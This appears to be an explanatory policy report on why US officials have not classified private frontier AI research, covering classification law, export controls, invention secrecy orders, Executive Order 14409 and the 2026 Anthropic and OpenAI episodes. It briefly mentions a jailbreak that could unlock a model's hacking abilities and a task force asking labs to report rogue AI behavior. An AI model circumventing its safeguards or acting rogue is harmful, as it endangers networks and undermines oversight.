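# Why the United States has not classified frontier AI research

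## What would it mean to classify frontier AI research?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the leading American ones and mostly decide for themselves what to publish, sell or keep private. The United States government keeps dangerous knowledge secret by classifying it. An authorized official marks the information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and then only people with a security clearance (a government finding that they can be trusted) and a need to know may see it. The law makes nuclear weapons information secret without any official having to decide. As of 6 December 2026, no public record shows the government classifying private AI companies' model research in either way.

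The lack of classification is puzzling because officials describe AI as important to national security. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump wrote that AI will be "among the most transformative technologies to national security" in American history. Four months later he put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new AI task force, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. Yet in the same memorandum Trump told the military and the intelligence agencies to get their AI mainly by adapting commercial and open-source products from many suppliers, and to build their own where a commercial product would not do.

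### What there is to keep secret

"AI research" covers several things, and a rule that protects one of them may not protect the others. Suppose a researcher at a private American lab finds a new training method that produces a model of a given ability with a tenth of the usual computing power. The lab uses the method to train a model, and tests show that the model can break into well-defended computer networks.

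People in the field call the method an algorithmic secret, meaning an unpublished technique for building or training models. It may fit on a few pages, and a researcher who changes jobs takes her knowledge of it with her. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that such secrets let others train powerful models with fewer resources. It also says that protecting them is probably more neglected than protecting model weights.

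Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. A thief who copied the weights in the example would have the network-breaking model but not the method for building its successor. Someone who stole the method would still need the chips to use it. The distinction also matters in law. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of how the government might restrict dangerous AI, concluded that the constitutional guarantee of free speech probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

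A government might also want to hide the finding that the model can break into networks, or the details of the test that established it, without hiding the method or the weights. Federal policy already does this in part. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) requires a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, while the research that produced the model stays with the company.

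Finally, a foreign intelligence service could be interested in researchers' names, travel and conversations with colleagues abroad. A government could try to control all of these without restricting any code.

### What each form of control would do

If the government did not intervene, the lab would treat the method as a trade secret. It would keep the method out of its publications and limit which employees can read the code, but it could choose to publish it at any time. Companies already keep a good deal secret this way. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition months before any planned release. A lab can therefore be very secretive without holding any classified information. Under the other forms of control, the government decides, at least in part, whether the method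 can be published.

Export control is the mildest of these. It requires a government license to send goods, software or technical information to foreign countries or people. The lab could keep using the method in the United States, but it would need a license to send it to an office abroad or to explain it to a foreign engineer in San Francisco, because the law counts that conversation as a "deemed export". In mid-2026 the Commerce Department issued export control directives on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. That July, lawyers at Paul, Weiss listed the directives among the scattered federal measures in a field with no overarching regulations.

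If the lab applied for a patent, the application could fall under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. When the head of an interested agency believes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, which withholds the patent and forbids disclosure. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of order. The first is mainly meant to prevent unlawful export, and it lets the applicant use the technical data as much as possible. The second applies the ordinary rules for classified material to applications that contain classified data. The third is a general order that covers the remaining cases. Each order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed.

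Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the order requires everyone who knows of the invention, not just the applicant, to keep silent or face fines or prison, and that the applicant can also lose the patent. The government doesn't need to have paid for the work, either. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, an order can cover an invention that a private person or company developed and owns outright. If the training method were put under such an order, the application would go unpublished and the lab would need permission to discuss its own discovery. But the process begins with a patent application, and a lab that prefers trade secrecy has no reason to file one.

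Classification in the strict sense does not depend on patents. Its rules stand in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed, and they set four conditions, all of which must hold:

- An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
- The government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.
- The information belongs to a listed category, such as weapons systems, cryptology, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
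- The official finds that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The training method could plausibly meet the last two conditions, since an official could describe what would follow if a rival used it to train stronger models. The ownership condition is harder to meet, because a method that a private lab found with its own money and staff is not obviously the government's in any of the listed senses. If the lab had found it while working under a Pentagon contract, an official could mark it Secret, and the lab could then share it only with cleared people who needed it. Even so, the order forbids classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, and officials must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it.

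A scheme designed for AI could drop the ownership condition. Mark and Scher discuss a version in which certain agencies could classify kinds of AI research even when it is done outside government. The researcher in the example would then need the government to declassify her method before she could publish it.

Nuclear information can be secret without any official deciding to classify it. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, describe ordinary classified information as "born in the open", because it becomes secret only when a government official acts. Restricted Data, the nuclear category in the Atomic Energy Act, is secret from the moment it is created, whether by a government laboratory or a university student. The category covers information about nuclear weapons and nuclear materials, but not general AI training methods. If Congress wrote an equivalent law for AI, a training method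 would be secret as soon as a researcher worked it out, before any official had heard of it. The researcher could then commit a crime by sharing it with reason to believe that the recipient would use it to injure the United States.

A security clearance applies to a person. Requiring one would restrict who may work on a method without changing the method itself, and a researcher who failed or refused the vetting would lose access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions to govern AI, describes vetting that can include questions about finances, drug habits and sexual preferences, as well as advance approval for trips to scientific conferences abroad.

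Some arrangements combine elements of several of these forms. Trump's NSPM-11 lets agencies offer willing companies help with personnel vetting, among other services, which is less than a clearance requirement. Under the voluntary review that followed Executive Order 14409, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) relayed a report that the developer's own employees would have only limited access to the model during that time. To those employees, such a rule would look a little like classification, but it would restrict only the use of one finished model for up to a month. Researchers could still write up their methods for publication during that period.

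### How far the public record reaches

Nobody outside the government can rule out a secrecy order on an AI patent application. FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of patent office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of September 2024. Agencies had imposed 356 new ones in the preceding twelve months, compared with 45 in fiscal year 2020. The table sorts the new orders by sponsoring agency and type but does not give their subject matter. The list of topics that can trigger a security review of an application is classified. The most recent version that outsiders can read dates from 1971, and Nestor found inflatable boats and solar generators on it. FAS, writing about the 2018 figures, concluded that the scope of invention secrecy "is not publicly known".

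Judging by the same table, an order against a private lab was unlikely in the years it covers. Private inventors received 21 new orders in fiscal 2020, 29 in 2021, one in 2022, 25 in 2023 and none in 2024. But the table has no figures for the last two years, and FAS does not count government contractors as private inventors, so these counts would leave out an order on work that an AI company did under government contract.

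Parts of AI policy are secret too. Trump ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, due within 90 days, for "sensitive national security issues". Semafor reported in August 2026 that the White House did not plan to release the details of its framework for reviewing frontier models. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished, leaving outsiders unsure even which models it covers. The test in Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* is whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could say what brings a model under review. If that test is fair, the problem extends to Congress.

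The newest and most direct evidence of hidden activity comes from VandeHei (2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published on 6 December, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays them. VandeHei compared the practice to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. This is one journalist's account, and he names no sources for those claims. He describes the government reviewing and delaying models and asking for a pause in some work on encryption, none of which is classification. But the account does show that the government and the labs can keep a sensitive matter private for months, because their talks about encryption began in the summer and came to light only around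 the start of December.

The lack of a public record is stronger evidence against some measures than others, though it can't rule any of them out. A general classification of a frontier lab's research would be very hard to hide because many employees would need clearances, some would leave or lose access to their own projects, and papers would stop appearing. But a single secrecy order, or a contract under which a few people at one company do classified work, could easily exist without outsiders knowing.

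### Three explanations

The government has apparently not gone further, and one reason may be that officials do not regard AI as a weapon. They can think it enormously important for national security and still see it as closer to electricity or the computer, a technology that benefits a country when it spreads widely. If so, they should be pressing for fast adoption and wide sales, and should show little interest in secrecy even where they have the power to impose it. They would probably change course mainly if a model did something that resembled the use of a weapon, such as breaking into networks.

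Another answer is that legal and practical barriers prevent classification, whatever officials believe. Mark and Scher argue that no agency has standing authority to classify AI research, so Congress would have to grant it. A ban on publishing the research would also be a prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops speech before publication, and American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In practice, classification would also be difficult because private employees whom the government has never vetted already have the knowledge. If this explanation is right, there should be evidence that officials tried to restrict the research and met obstacles, such as requests to Congress for new powers, plans that lawyers or judges stopped, or agencies using export rules for a purpose they weren't written for. Secrecy should also appear first in the government's own tests and contracts,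 where its authority is clearest.

The remaining possible explanation is that the government defers to the companies. It could do more but chooses not to, because it depends on them, trusts them, or fears slowing them down. If it is correct, there should be voluntary arrangements that the companies helped design, legal powers that the government doesn't use, and cases where it backs down when industry objects.

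These explanations can all be true at once. The same official may doubt that AI is a weapon, hear from lawyers that classification would fail in court, and want to stay on good terms with the labs. Much of the evidence will also fit more than one explanation. When an agency asks a company to pause a line of research instead of ordering it to, the agency may lack the power to give the order or may prefer not to use it. Cases in which the government clearly had a power and left it unused are more informative, because they count against the explanation that barriers stopped it. If officials treated a piece of research as a weapon and still only asked, that counts against the explanation that they doubted AI was a weapon.

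## What has the government done to control frontier AI so far?

The first federal measures on frontier AI required companies to give the government information about their models but did not stop them from sharing it with others. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president power over industry for national defense. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a figure it could calculate in advance, had to report the training to the government, along with who held the model weights, how it protected them, and the results of its safety tests. The order also directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on American machines.

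In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued its "AI diffusion" rule, which mostly governed exports of advanced chips but also required a license to export certain model weights. The license requirement applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose weights were not publicly available. The rule did not cover the research behind those models, so a lab could have published a full account of its training method without breaking it.

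Neither measure lasted. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would also rescind the diffusion rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the department's statement that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Legal barriers don't explain the retreat, at least for weights. Commerce had a rule restricting the export of frontier weights, and no court had struck it down, but the department gave it up because of the burden it would place on industry.

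The administration then left frontier models mostly alone for about a year. Its attitude changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. In early May, Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that Trump's team was on the verge of adopting many of Biden's policies.

### Executive Order 14409

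On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Much of the order is about defending computer networks. It tells agencies to harden their own systems, help rural hospitals and community banks get AI security tools, and set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate the search for software flaws. Section 3 covers AI models themselves.

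That section first gives several agencies 60 days to develop the classified cyber tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently not qualify.

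Biden's threshold was public and easy to calculate, but it measured computing power, which is only a rough guide to danger. Tech Policy Press pointed out that a developer can make a model more capable after the main training run with comparatively little extra computing. Testing what the model can do avoids that problem, but if the test is classified, a developer can't tell in advance whether its model will cross the threshold.

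The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. This gives an intelligence agency a formal role in judging commercial products. But the order places no legal duty on a company whose model the director designates. The company doesn't have to hand the model over, delay its release or keep anything about it secret.

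Once a model is designated, its developer can enter a voluntary arrangement, which the order directs agencies to design with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered. The government gets its 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can work with officials to choose those partners. The order makes the government's access subject to confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual-property requirements, so it treats the model as a company secret that the government has agreed to protect.

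Such a review could still reveal details of the research to officials. The Congressional Research Service warned that participating companies might face probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of their own attempts to make the model misbehave, and that federal systems holding such details would attract attackers. It read the order as treating advanced models as potential dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. It compared them to the sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. Governments license exports of such goods, but companies still develop and sell them commercially.

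Under its last clause, Section 3 cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Two limits on this clause later proved important: it restricts only what Section 3 authorizes, and the order's general provisions preserve every power that agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

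### A memorandum about getting more AI

Three days later Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) described the order and the memorandum together as a turn toward a "more cautious, custodial stance". That description fits the order better than the memorandum, which is mostly about getting AI into government faster. The memorandum gives agencies 120 days to review and update their purchasing processes, so that they can quickly bring in the newest models from several suppliers and national security staff no longer have worse tools than the public. In nuclear weapons work, by contrast, the government had the best technology and tried to keep it from everyone else.

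One paragraph concerns the protection of private labs. The White House told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced American AI. The dangers it has in mind include malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The help on offer may include:

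- intelligence about threats, and joint exercises in attacking the company's models
- assistance with vetting staff
- joint security research that companies can't undertake alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centers
- technical support like that which the government gives defense contractors

This list addresses many of the worries that lead people to propose classification, including spies among employees and theft from data centers. But a company can decline everything on it, and the paragraph doesn't stop even a participating company from publishing its findings.

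The memorandum is much stricter with companies that sell to the government. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier can switch off or secretly alter an AI system the military depends on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. These requirements rely on the government's power as a customer, so they would have little effect on a lab that didn't want its business.

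The memorandum's classified annex was due by 3 September. Its contents could matter, but its existence isn't a sign of a new approach to private research, because Biden's memorandum on the same subject, the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, had one too. That earlier annex dealt with adversaries' use of AI, among other things.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On the evening of Friday 12 June, ten days after the executive order, Anthropic turned off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers. Both were versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was on general sale, with safeguards meant to stop people from using its hacking abilities. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic had released it only to a limited group.

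Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that a Commerce Department directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, whether they lived abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees who weren't citizens. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in a note to clients titled *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

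The directive left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic argued that its scope forced the company to shut everyone out. The law firm's advice to clients helps explain why. Many requests to a model come from software, such as a sales platform, a coding tool or an automated agent, and the person who started the software may work for a customer's customer. If that person is a foreign national, the request could amount to a deemed export even when everyone involved is in the United States. Sorting users by nationality would have meant tracing those connections, and Anthropic had received the letter at the end of a working week.

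The ban on foreign employees came closest to controlling research. For 18 days the government apparently decided which employees of a private lab could use the lab's best models, as it would under a clearance system, although it decided by citizenship rather than by assessing each person. Researchers at AI companies use their newest models in their work, so the ban probably hindered their research. Still, nothing in the public accounts suggests that it stopped foreign staff from developing new training methods or anyone from publishing them.

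#### The likely legal basis

The government never published the Anthropic directive or its legal basis. Just Security judged the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis, since it is the Commerce Department's main authority over dual-use exports. Under that act, Commerce can privately send a company an "is informed" letter saying that it needs a license for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concerned particular buyers, while the Anthropic directive applied to every non-American.

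That power doesn't fit well with the reported reason for using it. According to Anthropic, officials acted after learning of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, that could expose Fable 5's hacking abilities. Hacking can do enormous harm, but a flawed safeguard on a commercial service is quite different from a weapons program. Unless Commerce relied on some other authority, it seems to have used the power for a problem it wasn't designed to address, as one would expect if officials had no law that suited their purpose. Just Security similarly wrote that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except one-off private directives.

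By choosing an export power, someone in the government treated a chatbot's hacking ability as dangerous enough for emergency controls, at least for a few weeks. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quoted, thought Anthropic had brought the controls on itself by describing its product as a munition in its press releases.

#### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company called the jailbreak narrow because it would unlock the hacking abilities in only one instance. It said the same trick would probably draw similar abilities out of other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not acted against. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

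If the comparison with GPT-5.5 is right, it is the most damaging of these points, because a directive against Anthropic alone would have kept very little from foreign hackers. Outsiders can't check the comparison. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government published nothing in reply. The company did agree that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process set out in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

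Some observers suspected that the jailbreak was a pretext. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic went to court. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the export directive was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security.

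This history makes the episode hard to use as a test of whether the government defers to AI companies. The government didn't defer to this one, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion, but it may be gentler with companies it isn't already fighting.

The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. By then, the department had shown other developers that it could take a product off the market in an afternoon.

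### OpenAI waits for permission

OpenAI, the next company to launch a major model, had planned an open release of GPT-5.6 for 26 June, while the directive against Anthropic was still in force. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who was taking part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that it limited the preview at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general release as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

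The request went beyond the text of the executive order. The order provides for government access before a model goes to trusted partners, but it doesn't mention a second wait between the trusted partners and the public, which is when GPT-5.6 was delayed. The government also made the request before the agencies had finished designing the voluntary framework, which was due more than a month later.

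The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it. By then, Tech Policy Press reported, roughly 100 organizations had been approved for early access to models, with no public criteria for approval. It also found no public explanation of what happens when the 30 days run out or how a developer could appeal. In October, Conner also asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

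The government could have published more without revealing its methods. Tech Policy Press noted that export rules on encryption long stated the key lengths that brought a product under control, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. With a similar public threshold for AI, developers would at least know when to expect a review.

The NSA wanted a larger part in the reviews. In late August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency had taken a key role in the voluntary testing program. The agency's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part.

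### Is it a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in its piece on the framework that these steps together amount to licensing, though it conceded that no single step creates a license. It said they let the president set the standards for new models, decide who sees them early and determine when the public gets them, all without explicit authority from Congress. In its view, OpenAI agreed to wait because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The think tank feared that a president could use the same informal power to reward friends, for instance by approving one company's model while holding back a competitor's.

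The other side can point to the order's clause against mandatory licensing and to the legal limits on executive orders. Tech Policy Press, which is critical of the framework, observed that an executive order can't create new compulsory rules or penalties unless an existing statute supports them. In its view, the government can't force a developer to hand over a model for review without invoking the Defense Production Act. As far as outsiders can tell, a company that declined would not break any rule in the framework.

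"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of the GPT-5.6 launch. OpenAI wanted to release the model, the government asked it to hold back, and the broad release followed the government's approval. There is less evidence that the administration punishes companies for refusing to cooperate. The export directive restricting Anthropic was reportedly about a jailbreak, and public accounts don't describe the company refusing a review. Whatever the reason for that directive, a developer deciding whether to refuse a government request would still have to consider the possibility of receiving one.

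Even a full licensing system would be much less restrictive than classification. A drug company needs the government's approval to sell a new drug, but it can publish the chemistry at any time. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers could have described how they trained GPT-5.6 while the company waited to sell it. So far, the government has seemed more worried about people using powerful models than about people learning how to make them.

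### Self-policing and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn, the administration's public statements again expressed more trust in the companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies had promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor and a committee of each board to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the accord's text, it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

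Five days later Trump created the task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He named it the Super Intelligence Force because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". According to an Associated Press report in Fortune, its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the government's personnel chief. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate federal work on keeping the American lead in AI and protecting the public. It is also meant to consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

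That remit is strange for a body meant to bring AI under secrecy, because the intelligence chief who leads it is supposed to talk to consumer groups and churches, among others. The force began work in mid-October, and Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the force had told AI labs to report incidents of rogue behavior by their systems and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A 120-day period starting then would end in February 2027.

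In VandeHei's view, the NSA's hidden work on AI safety was almost certainly a less public reason for appointing Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. VandeHei described the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models.

VandeHei's claim that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" is also hard to reconcile with the known cases. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fit "pulled back", and GPT-5.6 might count if a delay is enough, but no public case fits "rejected". VandeHei named no models, so readers can't tell whether he was counting these three or others that were never made public. If there were others, the companies also kept quiet about them, which would suggest a closer and more settled relationship with the government than the quarrel over Fable did. He also wrote that it wasn't entirely clear why the administration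 keeps this heavier regulation out of public view.

On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA was disputing accounts that it had asked companies to pause research on breaking encryption.

### What is secret and what is not

Not everything that the government has withheld is classified. Some of it officials have simply chosen not to release.

| Matter | What keeps it from the public |
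|---|---|
| Cyber tests and the threshold for covered frontier models | Classification, under Executive Order 14409 |
| Annex to NSPM-11 | Classification |
| Framework for reviewing models before release | The White House's decision not to publish it |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | Officials have published none |
| Commerce's directive to Anthropic | Commerce has not released it |
| Training methods and other unpublished research | The company's own choice |
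| Weights of closed models | The company's own choice |

The two classified items in the table are the government's own work. Officials wrote the annex, developed the tests and set the threshold, so the government clearly owns the information. If the law prevents officials from classifying information the government doesn't own, we should expect them to classify work like this first. But this is only weak evidence for that explanation, because a government with no interest in controlling private research would also hide its hacking tests from foreign hackers.

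The government has become more secretive about testing AI models since the order. Days after Trump signed it, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, to stop publishing reports of its assessments, as Tech Policy Press noted. NSPM-11 also calls for standard methods of testing AI for national security use, at "appropriate classification levels".

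As a result, the researchers who built a model may not be allowed to know exactly how the NSA tested it or how close it came to the threshold. They still know how they trained it and can publish the method if their employer agrees.

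## Can existing law make a private company's research classified?

The government can make a private company's research secret under Executive Order 13526 if the company did the work for the government, or under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 if the company described it in a patent application. Apart from these cases and nuclear weapons data, officials seem to have no general power to classify it. If a lab found a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power, the government's power to keep the method secret would depend less on how dangerous it was than on who paid for the work and whether anyone had applied for a patent.

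### What officials may classify

President Obama's 2009 classification order is still in force. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.13 Classification*, part of the security rules for government contractors, required officials to classify under it as of 20 July 2026. Within the Department of Defense, the order and the department's own manual "provide the only authority for applying security classification to information", apart from the Atomic Energy Act, according to the department's *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012, last amended in January 2025). A general who thinks a training method is dangerous therefore has no broader power to classify it.

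Of the order's four conditions, the one about ownership is the biggest obstacle to classifying private research. Under the White House text, officials may classify only information "owned by, produced by or for" the government, or information under its control. The order's definition of "information" contains the same limit, so a method that a lab developed with its own money neither meets the condition nor counts as information under the order.

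"Control" is the vaguest of these words, and an official might argue that the government controls a lab's research because it can restrict the lab's exports. The 1995 White House order that Obama's replaced counts against that reading. It defined control as the authority of "the agency that originates information" to regulate access to it, and no agency originates a method that a private researcher worked out. Obama's order kept the word without the definition, so a court could read it more broadly. But the sanctions in Obama's order apply only to federal employees and to agencies' contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. If Obama had meant officials to classify any research they could regulate, he would presumably have made the people doing that research subject to sanctions too.

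The voluntary review of frontier models raises a harder question, because it gives the government access to the model itself. An official might argue that a copy on an NSA computer is under the government's control and can therefore be classified. That would be strange under Trump's 2026 White House order, which makes the access subject to protections for the developer's intellectual property. Classifying the copy would also achieve little, since the lab would still have its own copy and its researchers would still know how they trained the model.

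The order's list of subjects is much less of an obstacle. It includes "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", as well as the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems that bear on national security. Those categories are probably broad enough for an official to include both the training method and the finding that the model can break into networks.

The order's exception for basic research covers only work "not clearly related to the national security". It would probably protect a mathematical result about why neural networks learn, but it would give less protection to the training method. The order doesn't define basic research, and an official could argue that a cheaper way to build a model that can break into computer networks is applied work, or that it is clearly related to national security. If the government did own the method, the exception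 probably wouldn't keep it unclassified.

Smaller limits would also matter. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition, which might help a lab that suspected the government of favoring a rival. They normally set declassification for ten years ahead if they can't name an earlier date, or for up to 25 years ahead if the material is more sensitive. Ten years is a long time in AI. In December 2016, nobody had yet published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

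### How government work brings research inside the order

If the NSA hires the lab to adapt its network-breaking model for espionage, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the agency to give the lab a document identifying which elements of the work are classified. The lab's employees can't make original classification decisions, but they must mark anything they write that repeats or paraphrases classified information. If the lab thinks the agency has classified too much, it can object in writing. If it gets no answer within 120 days, it can appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies, but the agency otherwise has the final say.

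If a researcher develops a training method while working on a government contract, she has produced it for the government, and an official could classify it. The Department of Defense limits access to people who have a clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and need the information for an authorized government function, which is unlikely to include improving a commercial chatbot.

The case is different if she works in another part of the same company, on a consumer product, and has never seen the contract. The contractor rules deal with this situation directly. Information that a contractor develops outside a classified contract is eligible for classification only if it passes two tests:

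- It incorporates classified information that the government had already given the contractor.
- The government owns it at least in part, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.

Her method fails both. A company could therefore hold many secret contracts and still publish what its consumer division discovers. But if the company thinks officials should classify one of its discoveries, it must protect the discovery and submit it to an interested agency, which has 30 days to decide under Obama's order.

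Officials sometimes want to classify a private idea but can't. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Proprietary information* (1979) covers cases in which NASA turns down a company's proposal but thinks it would merit classification "if it were under Government jurisdiction". NASA should then tell the company why, if that is safe, and instruct the company to protect the proposal as though it were classified until another agency gives an "advisory" opinion. A company that brings the government a sensitive idea may therefore come under pressure to keep quiet, even though the idea isn't classified.

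Research funded by grants can also fall under the order. A university group with a Pentagon grant has the same duty as a contractor to report results that it believes need classifying. Whether the group produced those results "for" the government would depend partly on the terms of the grant. The rule about basic research would protect much university research from classification.

Currently, a frontier lab's research may be most likely to become classified through information the government shares with the lab. Trump's order lets agencies share the results of their classified cyber tests with developers. If the NSA told a few cleared employees how the lab's model got into a simulated network, a memo repeating those details would be classified. If the lab then changed its training to remove the weakness, a full description of the change might reveal the test, and officials could classify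 that part. They still could not classify the original method, because the lab had it before the NSA shared anything.

Selling the government a finished product doesn't bring the research behind it into the classification system. A lab that built a model with money from investors and subscribers didn't do the research for the Pentagon, even if the Pentagon later buys access. The contract terms that Anthropic refused in February concerned how the military could use its models, not who owned the research. Trump's NSPM-11 tells agencies to adapt commercial products, so it leaves most frontier research outside the classification system. The government could bring more of it inside by commissioning research instead.

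### The Invention Secrecy Act, step by step

Under the Invention Secrecy Act, it doesn't matter who paid for the work. The process starts with a patent application and runs as follows:

1. The patent office screens new applications and shows defense agencies those that might harm national security if published.
2. The head of an interested agency decides whether publication would be "detrimental to national security".
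3. If the answer is yes, the Commissioner for Patents has no discretion to refuse an order, as the office's notice in the Federal Register (2025) makes clear.
4. The agency can have the order renewed year after year. Meanwhile the office can take the application only part of the way toward a patent, as PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms* notes.
5. Anyone who knows of the order and willfully discloses the invention without permission risks up to two years in prison and a fine.
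6. The inventor can ask the agency for compensation and can sue if the offer is too low.

An American lab can't avoid this by filing abroad first. If the invention was made in the United States, the lab needs a license to file in another country unless six months have passed since its American application. Officials can review the invention when the lab applies for that license.

Compensation for a secrecy order can be modest. Two inventors, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, sued over an order in 2014 and settled with the government for $63,000 in 2015, according to documents FAS collected. A frontier lab could claim far more for a method that cut its training costs by 90 percent, which might make an agency hesitate to issue an order.

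#### How many orders there are

The number of secrecy orders has apparently grown slightly since September 2024, when it was 6,471. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated since then, gives a newer total of 6,543. It lists 102 new orders and 30 removals for 2025, which exactly account for the increase from the previous year's official total. *Your patent sucks*, a video about secrecy orders, gives the same total and reports 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025. Neither source is official, but their agreement is reassuring.

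Adding those figures to the official ones gives 776 new orders from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 94 (about one in eight) bound private inventors whose work had no government support. The public figures don't show how many such orders are still in effect. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that most secrecy orders apply to inventions developed with government support.

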